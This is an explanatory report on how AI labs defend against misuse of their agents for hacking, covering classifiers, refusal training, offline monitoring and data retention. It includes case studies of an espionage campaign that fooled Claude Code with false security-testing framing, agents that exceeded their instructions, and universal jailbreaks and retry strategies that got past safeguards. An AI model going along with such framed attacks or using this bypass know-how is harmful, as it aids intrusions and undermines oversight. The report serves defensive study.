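# How frontier AI labs defend against hacking with their agents: classifiers, refusals and defensive agents

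## How agents are misused for hacking and where a lab can step in

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. By 2026 their models could do much of a skilled hacker's work, so the labs had to build defences against customers who wanted to use the models for hacking.

Most of the worry concerns agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. A program around the model, called scaffolding, gives it a goal, runs each command it writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next command, sometimes for days. Someone who gets attack code from a chatbot still has to know where to run it and what to do when it fails, whereas an agent can run the code itself, read the error message and try something else.

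The same ability is very useful to defenders. A company that wants a secure website needs someone to look for holes in it, using largely the same commands an intruder would. Security people call such work dual use. A lab that refused all of it would turn away the people who repair software along with those who attack it, so the labs try to make misuse harder while still allowing most security work.

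### The stages of an intrusion

A break-in usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run and whose passwords have already leaked. The attacker then looks for a flaw, which may be a programming error or a server left unsecured. Using the flaw requires an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into access or control. A flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it. The first machine breached rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting passwords and privileges along the way (lateral movement). Finally, the attacker may copy out data, encrypt it for ransom or shut systems down.

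Agents now help at every one of these stages, though not equally. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, judged in July 2026 that AI had cut some reconnaissance and flaw-finding work from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Some exploit tests are now too easy to measure further gains. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated network attacks, the newer model averaged 100% and the older one 94%. Evasion, or avoiding detection, was the only area where the newer model showed almost no gain, with 52% against 51%.

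Attackers use AI models for less than the models can do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's requests against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two thirds of the accounts (560) had used the model to write malware, nearly as many to disguise files or code, and 56% to collect data from compromised machines. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the network. The model mostly helped with preparation, even though 80% of the users worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands itself.

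That was changing within the year. Between the first and second six months, use of the model to discover accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, while phishing, a common way of getting in, fell 8.6%. Anthropic also scored each account from 0 to 100 for the risk it posed with AI's help, and the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample also includes only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify. And Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), so the most capable attackers may well have gone elsewhere to avoid the monitoring.

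*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Much of the rise came from freely available agent frameworks designed for testing one's own defences. These frameworks were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than people working without such tools, but they were also noisy and so easy to detect. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw.

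### The British network test of December 2026

Those incidents involved poorly maintained networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a controlled test of whether an agent could compromise a well-maintained one.

AISI's earlier benchmark was a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI thought the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

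AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered parts (corporate, management and research), encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. An agent started on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection but no login. It was told only to recover the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research part.

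GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The agents did original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

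AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, so the result describes the bare models and not the product that customers use. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI investigated alarms or threw the intruder out. A Windows feature that shields login secrets was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent patches. An error in the router's configuration also let the agents reach protected internal services directly, when AISI had meant them to break into outlying machines first.

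So the test does not show that either model could get through a real company's network while a security team was watching. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The findings are compatible because Zero Energy was hardened but lacked some protections. However, the test may understate the models' abilities. AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved the results.

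OpenAI had anticipated something like this. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its internal risk framework above the "High" level of earlier models. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI tested with the safeguards off, so its result is a fair measure of what those safeguards have to block.

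### Where a lab can act

A lab has six places to intervene, running from before the model exists to the software that an attacker would target.

- Training data. The lab can remove material about attacks before training, so that the model never learns some of it. This is among the few measures that still work once a lab publishes a model for anyone to download, because users then run it on their own machines, out of reach of the lab's filters.
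- Model training. In refusal training the lab trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. The lab can also vary how much the model declines: OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts that it considers higher risk.
- Live screening. A classifier, a separate automated system, judges whether an exchange is harmful and can block it; some labs put a cheap classifier in front of a more careful one. A block need not mean a refusal. With Anthropic's Claude Fable model, a flagged request goes to a less capable model instead, an arrangement called fallback.
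- Account monitoring. Offline monitoring means analysing stored traffic after the event to find patterns that no single request reveals, and it can end in a ban. The 832 accounts above came to light through a mixture of automated safeguards and human investigation.
- Access rules. The lab decides who gets which model, and with what restrictions. Verified access loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the lab has checked.
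- Repair. Labs and their customers can use agents to find and fix flaws before an attacker does. AISI tried this on a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks with a range of frontier models, and AISI found, among other things, an unknown error in its cloud set-up that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Which of these measures is useful depends on the stage of the intrusion. Early requests are hard to judge. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used the most common techniques, such as evading defences or writing targeted phishing messages, at about the same rate. Lateral movement was the best marker of a dangerous account. The 54 accounts that used it had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 overall. The number of techniques an account used predicted its risk only weakly. Anthropic has therefore widened its classifiers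 to catch later-stage techniques, and it blocks some activities outright, such as developing ransomware or extracting data in bulk. It sends higher-risk dual-use work through a verification programme.

Labs have also had to contain their own experiments. Martin reported in September that models under security testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems in the summer of 2026, usually by simple methods such as logging in with exposed credentials. OpenAI's August measures for Astra included isolated test environments, automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and a security team to interrupt risky runs.

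### Recall, false positives and base rates

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works: recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it blocks. Labs tend to publish these figures, which are easy to misread because neither gives the chance that a blocked user intended harm.

When few exchanges are harmful, a filter with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a lab handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 960 of the harmful exchanges and misses 40. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless exchanges, or 9,990. More than 90% of its 10,950 blocks are therefore mistakes.

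The problem is the base rate, the proportion of exchanges that are harmful. When harm is rare, wrongful blocks can outnumber correct ones even if the filter seldom errs on harmless exchanges. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, still leaves 999 wrongful blocks alongside the 960 correct ones. Applying the filter to a group with a higher base rate improves its accuracy more. If one exchange in ten were harmful, the original filter would correctly block 96,000 out of a million and wrongly block 9,000, so about 91% of its blocks would be right. This is a good argument for screening accounts with a suspicious history more strictly and exempting verified professionals from the strictest screening.

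The people wrongly blocked by safeguards against hacking are mostly defenders, because their requests look most like an attacker's. Mishcon de Reya's testing of Claude Fable found that the model's safeguards interrupted security professionals during routine work that would not help an attacker. A lab can reduce such errors by making the filter less sensitive, but the same classifier will then usually miss more harmful exchanges. The right balance between these errors depends on how much harm one missed exchange can do, and the filter has more than one chance to catch an attack that takes many steps.

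### Raising the cost of an attack

No lab expects to stop every attempt, so labs usually aim to make each success more expensive, which leaves fewer attacks worth attempting. If one attempt in eight succeeds, a success costs the attacker about eight times as much as a single attempt, on average. The attacker also loses time and risks exposure.

A long attack seems to favour the lab. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps, each needing the model's help, and the safeguards have a recall of only 10%, so each request gets past them with probability 0.9. The chance that all 20 requests get through is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so even this weak filter would stop about seven attacks in eight.

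This calculation assumes that one block ends the attempt, but an attacker has every reason to try again. If the attacker can repeat a blocked request, and each try has the same 0.9 chance of getting through, then a step takes 1.11 tries on average and the whole chain takes about 22 requests instead of 20. The attack then succeeds almost every time, with about 11% more requests. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the retries would add about $19.

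Suppose instead that every block forces the attacker back to the beginning. The average success then takes about 72 requests, since most failed attempts end early, and costs around $600, which is negligible for a criminal gang expecting a ransom. Losing an account at each block is a stronger deterrent. The attacker loses about seven for every success in this example, and each account needs a new identity and means of payment and leaves traces for an investigator. Part of the deterrence attributed to the filter in this calculation therefore comes from account monitoring. This deterrent is also limited, because the NCSC found attackers turning to cheap, capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A lab can only deny the attacker its model's uplift, meaning what the model adds to what other available tools already allow.

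The multiplication also assumes that the 20 steps are independent, which may not hold if the attacker has a jailbreak, a way of prompting or using a model that gets past its safeguards. Testers call a jailbreak universal if it works on most or all harmful tasks in a field. With a universal jailbreak, the steps pass or fail together, so an attacker whose technique has a 0.9 chance of working gets through the whole chain with a probability of 0.9, rather than the 0.12 calculated for independent steps. Once the technique has worked, the attacker can reuse it against other victims until the lab notices and closes the gap. A single universal jailbreak can therefore matter more than many isolated failures that leave the same average recall. OpenAI has used automated red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to test them, to look for universal jailbreaks in particular. For Astra, it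 also extended its safeguards to take account of context across separate conversations.

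## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and believes this was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

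The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, some of them at major technology companies and government agencies.

### How the agent and its operators divided the work

The attackers had written a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave these to several copies of Claude Code. The program recorded its progress, so a campaign could stop and pick up where it left off days later. Guru and colleagues later disclosed that the agent ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools installed. It reached those tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Nearly all the tools were free ones that professional security testers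 use, and the attackers' own engineering went into connecting them.

People chose the targets. The agents then mapped several networks at once, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits and reported what they had found. A person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to a real attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the choice of which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

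Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume and pace of the requests, which at the peak numbered in the thousands and arrived at several per second. The model also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen material instead of explaining things to a human reader.

The agent made many mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably less of an obstacle now, because GPT-6.2 Astra passed AISI's Zero Energy test, which it could not have done with invented results.

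### Why the model went along with it

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the operators falsely presented their work as security testing for legitimate firms, and each job looked harmless on its own. Real testers send much the same requests every day. The difference depended on who owned the target and whether the owner had agreed to the test, and Claude's only information about that came from the operators.

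The group's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Each request could look innocent on its own, but the attack was easier to recognise after thousands of requests against 30 organisations. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long detection took.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the operation, using Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and shared what they learned with the authorities. The notices mattered as much as the bans, because a banned attacker loses the agent but keeps any stolen passwords and backdoors into the network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and only the victims could revoke that access.

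### How offline monitoring works

In offline monitoring, the lab keeps prompts and outputs for a time, and automated systems search them for signs of abuse and flag accounts for closer review. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and then extracted the attack techniques described in the summary. An investigator can read a summary much faster than weeks of commands and program output.

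To decide which accounts matter most, Anthropic uses a risk score with three components: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how serious the actual or potential impact is. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who has built working malware with the model's help but, as far as the lab can tell, has not yet attacked anyone, even though a lab wants to find such accounts early. Because the components are added, the score can rank cases by how worrying they are but cannot predict whether an attack will succeed.

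GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, though it had used only 30 catalogued techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many, and several low-risk accounts had used more. The group was unusual because its agent carried out one stage after another and decided for itself what to do next. A count of techniques would have missed this, and the standard catalogue of attack techniques has no entry for it. Anthropic is therefore developing separate signals, such as long runs of steps without human input and decisions by the agent to move to a new machine.

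Investigators also look for links between accounts, because someone who spreads an attack over ten accounts can keep each of them looking fairly ordinary. In 2026, Anthropic found several groups of users that had their own tools and ways of working and seemed largely unconnected. But their methods and aims were so similar that the company concluded they were part of one operation by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters.

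People then confirm real misuse and clear the false alarms, but they can handle only a small part of the total. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of every kind between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Most of those accounts cannot have received anything like the ten-day investigation of GTG-1002.

A completed investigation can also help a lab improve its live filters, so that they stop similar attacks in progress. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. After the study of the 832 accounts, it extended its activation probes, which are small classifiers that need little compute and analyse the model's internal numerical state instead of its text.

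### The 30-day rule

None of this works if the lab deletes the traffic immediately. Many businesses had contracts that required immediate deletion, an arrangement called zero data retention. An automated filter can still check each exchange as it happens, but the lab can't compare today's requests with last week's. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

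The change came on 9 June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for Fable, its less restricted counterpart Mythos and future models of similar ability. Anthropic reasoned that espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns and repeated attempts to find a gap in the safeguards become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged the content, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer.

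Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but the rule was a large change for businesses with zero-retention contracts. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, warned clients that the rule overrode those contracts for any traffic sent to the new models, with no way to opt out.

Thirty days is not long compared with some of the attacks Anthropic has since described. One extortion group used a single stolen account key for about three weeks, which fits inside the window. A political activist's campaign lasted a month, so by the end its first requests would have been about to be deleted, unless something had flagged them earlier. A spy who sends a few requests a week would have only a few requests stored at any one time.

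### Monitoring data that the lab does not hold

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties that make it hard to leave client data with a supplier for a month. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the traffic in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

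Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the service entered public beta in November. Customers receive each alert as a "Safety Case", a file that contains no prompts or responses and that they can load into their existing security software. The system can also detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database its user never meant it to open. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the 30-day requirement still applies to every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2, but eligible organisations can meet it through this service.

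The compromise has drawbacks for the lab. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the company does not use them to train classifiers, so finding an attack this way does less to improve the live filters. While the service was being built, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so for those weeks Anthropic had no stored traffic from them to search for patterns.

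OpenAI had announced a similar system a few weeks earlier. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated monitoring across related interactions, with the content either stored on the customer's infrastructure or encrypted on OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI can restrict the account on that basis, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

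An alert sent only to the customer is useful if a thief is using the customer's account, but useless if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic reduces the risk of alerting an attacker by deciding which organisations are eligible. Those it consulted were mostly large, well-known companies, and GTG-1002 would have been unlikely to qualify.

### From extortion to stolen keys

Anthropic had traced intrusions to Claude Code before the espionage campaign. In August 2025, it reported on an extortionist whose activity it had identified in June. The attacker got into victims' networks through compromised VPNs, which let staff connect from outside. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking". The operator states a general goal, and the model examines the network, writes and runs scripts, and keeps trying until it reaches that goal. People still directed those operations closely. Three months later,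 GTG-1002 attacked on a larger scale with much less human involvement.

By September 2026, the approach had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports the espionage campaign's operating model among every class of attacker investigated. In most cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anyone can now download a framework that provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself.

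One of the groups, which resembles GTG-1002 in its aims, spied on Ukrainian and European governments. Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Defenders have long relied on each new detection forcing attackers to spend time and money, but these repairs took little human effort. Another group, whose Chinese-speaking members included two undergraduates, ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

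The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were closer to the extortionist of 2025. They broke into companies, stole data and threatened to publish it. In one breach, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. In 2025, Anthropic had treated the extortion case and the espionage case as two distinct levels of autonomy, but a year later ordinary criminals had reached the higher level, that of the espionage case.

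Several of these attackers also used stolen API keys, so losing an account mattered less to them. An API key is a secret code that connects a business's software to a model and identifies the account to be charged. The affiliates stole keys from their victims and used them to attack other organisations. The activist mentioned above, a French speaker who targeted European political parties and media, ran the entire campaign on stolen keys and switched between them to blend in with their owners' traffic. The thief pays nothing, needs no new identity, and appears to be a legitimate customer. The lab has to notice that a known customer has started to behave strangely, which again requires a record of that customer's past behaviour.

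### How strong is the evidence?

Other researchers had little evidence against which to check the November 2025 report. Security companies that describe an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of its malware. Other organisations can test the account by searching their own records for these traces. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. It also attributed the group to the Chinese state with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but did not set out its evidence. The lack of indicators may have hurt defenders less than usual, because freely available tools leave few distinctive traces, but server addresses would still have been useful.

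The degree of autonomy is also open to dispute, because "80–90% of tactical work" could refer to requests, tasks or hours. In both examples with timings, the operator's share of the hours was between 1% and 14%. Anthropic's estimate of the human share of total effort is higher, at 10–20%, perhaps because it includes setting up each campaign. Time is a poor measure of who was in control, since the operator who spent ten minutes deciding whether to attack made a more important choice than any the agent made in the preceding hours. A sceptic can therefore accept every number in the report and still describe the campaign as people using very fast tools. The distinction hardly matters to a victim, because the agent needed so little attention that a few operators could attack 30 organisations at once.

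Anthropic's later publications answer some of these doubts. Guru and colleagues added technical detail about GTG-1002 in June 2026, and the September report contains indicators of compromise for several groups. The Russian case also has outside support. Public reporting had linked the same actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group, and in July 2026 Microsoft had independently described one of the actor's methods, intercepting hotel guests' Wi-Fi connections. The claims about GTG-1002 still depend mainly on Anthropic's own account.

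Even a fully documented case provides no information about the attacks a lab missed. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable rather than typical, so they don't show how severe the average case is. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many a lab missed, either. If a lab bans 800 accounts for hacking, it may have caught 80% of 1,000 such accounts or 10% of 8,000.

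The same problem affects the September report's most reassuring result, that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. All the hacking cases involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable's safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Fable had also been on sale for less than three months of the period, and attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards that already did what they needed. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of Fable.

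A lab would need a second source of cases, independent of its own monitoring, to estimate the share of attacks it misses. If investigators working for victims found 20 intrusions that had used the lab's model, and the lab had already caught 15 of them, it would be catching around 75% of such attacks, assuming that both were equally likely to find any given attack. This comparison is hard to make in practice because a victim sees commands arriving at its servers but can rarely tell which model, if any, wrote them.

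## GPT-6 Astra: training a model to refuse attack requests

Offline monitoring often catches an attacker only after the model has helped. Refusal training acts earlier, and it still works when every outside filter is off. OpenAI put more work into refusal training for GPT-6 Astra than it had before. The model, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first at the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

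### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a piece of malware as readily as any other text. The lab then writes down what the model should refuse and trains it to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sorts hacking requests by risk. The model should help fully with low-risk dual-use work, such as a lesson on a common kind of attack. It should refuse harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or planting malware. High-risk dual-use work falls between these two categories and includes complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning and using agents to look for flaws. For these requests, the model should give as much help as it can without the dangerous details, which OpenAI calls a safe completion.

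The lab then collects or writes example conversations in which the responses follow the policy, and trains the model to imitate them. Imitation works best on requests that resemble the examples, so labs add reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same request, a grader (usually another model) scores each one against the policy, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

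Grading is harder for agents, because an agent can give a cautious answer and still run a harmful command. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has been adding simulated agent tasks since GPT-5.5 to teach its models to act safely as well as answer safely.

The penalties for different mistakes determine how likely a request must be to come from an attacker before the model refuses it. Suppose that helping a legitimate user earns one point, helping an attacker loses nine, and refusing earns nothing. If a share p of similar-looking requests comes from attackers, helping earns (1 − p) − 9p points on average, which is positive only when p is below 10%. Training pushes the model to help below that share and refuse above it. If the penalty for helping an attacker rises to 99 points, the limit falls to 1%, and the model starts refusing requests that are very probably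 innocent.

A model can also give partial help. If someone asks for an exploit for a known flaw, the model can instead explain the flaw and help install the patch. This is useful to a defender, but an attacker gains much less from it than from a working exploit.

Finally, OpenAI trains the model against jailbreaks by attacking it and rewarding it for resisting. The company has automated much of this work with an attacker model called GPT-Red. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how GPT-Red learned to find new attacks through self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other.

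### OpenAI's safeguards from February to September 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in hacking ability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests. A two-stage monitor backed up the model's refusals by checking prompts, tool calls and outputs. OpenAI also recorded strikes against accounts, had experts review serious cases and sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. Any logged-in user could still get high-risk dual-use help, but those who frequently asked for it had to verify their identity to keep getting it.

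The default was stricter by July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor now blocked everyone outside the verified-access programme from using agents to search for flaws on a large scale and from developing chained exploits. A fast classifier first picked out conversations about hacking or biology, then a slower reasoning model checked them against the policy and blocked high-risk responses. OpenAI also added activation probes, which can pause a reply while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

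OpenAI says the new safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. This figure does not distinguish attackers from defenders whose activity looks similar. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards inconvenienced harmless users and let them retry blocked prompts on a weaker model. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole monitoring system had a recall of 80.6% for hacking, compared with 94.8% for biology.

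These outer layers were important because GPT-5.6 Sol itself resisted jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% when not, so the jailbreak barely reduced its hacking ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened them against this attack.

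That last figure applies to one repaired technique. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without weakening its abilities. Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. OpenAI worked to fix the gaps AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

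OpenAI focused on universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argued that the attacker's effort "increases exponentially" if every turn needs its own jailbreak. As with the earlier 20-step attack, this holds only if each block forces the attacker to start again.

OpenAI trained Astra more heavily against jailbreaks and gave it a second, stricter refusal boundary, under which it declines most of the dual-use work it would normally accept. OpenAI applies this boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so Astra may refuse a request from one account that it would accept from another.

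OpenAI also widened what its monitors take into account for these users and improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. Depending on the result, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, restrict it, invite the user to apply for verified access or ban the user. These measures start only after something raises suspicion, so a new attacker who behaves carefully still faces the standard boundary.

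In tests of the full set of safeguards, previously reported hacking jailbreaks no longer led to successful exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required that it increase the forbidden help the model gave and leave the model capable enough for that help to be useful. The card's safeguards section doesn't report a similar test by AISI, whose testers had broken through the safeguards of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, within hours.

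These results are for GPT-6 Astra and may not hold for the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safeguards were off in AISI's network test.

### What the 91.5% figure measures

On OpenAI's hacking jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra had therefore complied with the remaining 8.5%. But every prompt was a jailbreak attempt, written by attacker models, such as GPT-Red, that were instructed to get past GPT models. OpenAI also ran the test without the classifiers that protect the model in normal use.

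The choice of prompts favours Astra in the comparison. OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to score low, and Astra had trained on attacks from some of the same sources. To check whether the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It published only the combined score. Even if all of Astra's failures fell in that half, it would have refused 83% of those prompts, which is a high rate for attacks of a kind it had not trained on.

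The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Astra's runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's runs from 53.9% to 64.1%.

In this test, a reply counts as a refusal if it gives no unsafe assistance, so a safe completion presumably counts too. A failure is a reply that gives some unsafe assistance, which could range from a useful hint to a working exploit. The 8.5% is therefore the rate of unsafe replies, and the rate of successful attacks would be lower where an attacker needs many such replies.

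OpenAI also scored its models on conversations drawn from real use and on simulated agent tasks built from real hacking-related traffic. A score of 0 means clearly disallowed behaviour, and 1 means safe and allowed behaviour. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

| Model | Hacking jailbreaks refused | Safety score, real chats | Safety score, simulated agent tasks |
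|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 0.928 | 0.963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 0.951 | 0.987 |

Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the real chats and slightly better on the agent tasks, but it was much more resistant to jailbreaks. The new training seems mainly to have made the model harder to trick, with little change on requests its predecessor already handled well.

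### What happens when an attacker retries

If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The same calculation gives more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose refusal rate is coincidentally also 59%. If attempts are independent, Astra's advantage against an attacker who makes repeated attempts is therefore much smaller than the single-attempt figures suggest.

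Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. Suppose four fifths of them have a 0.5% chance of succeeding per attempt and the other fifth have a 40.5% chance. The average is still 8.5%, but only about 24% of the requests would succeed within ten attempts, because retrying does little for the difficult ones. Any variation of this kind brings the result below the 59% expected if every request had the same 8.5% chance.

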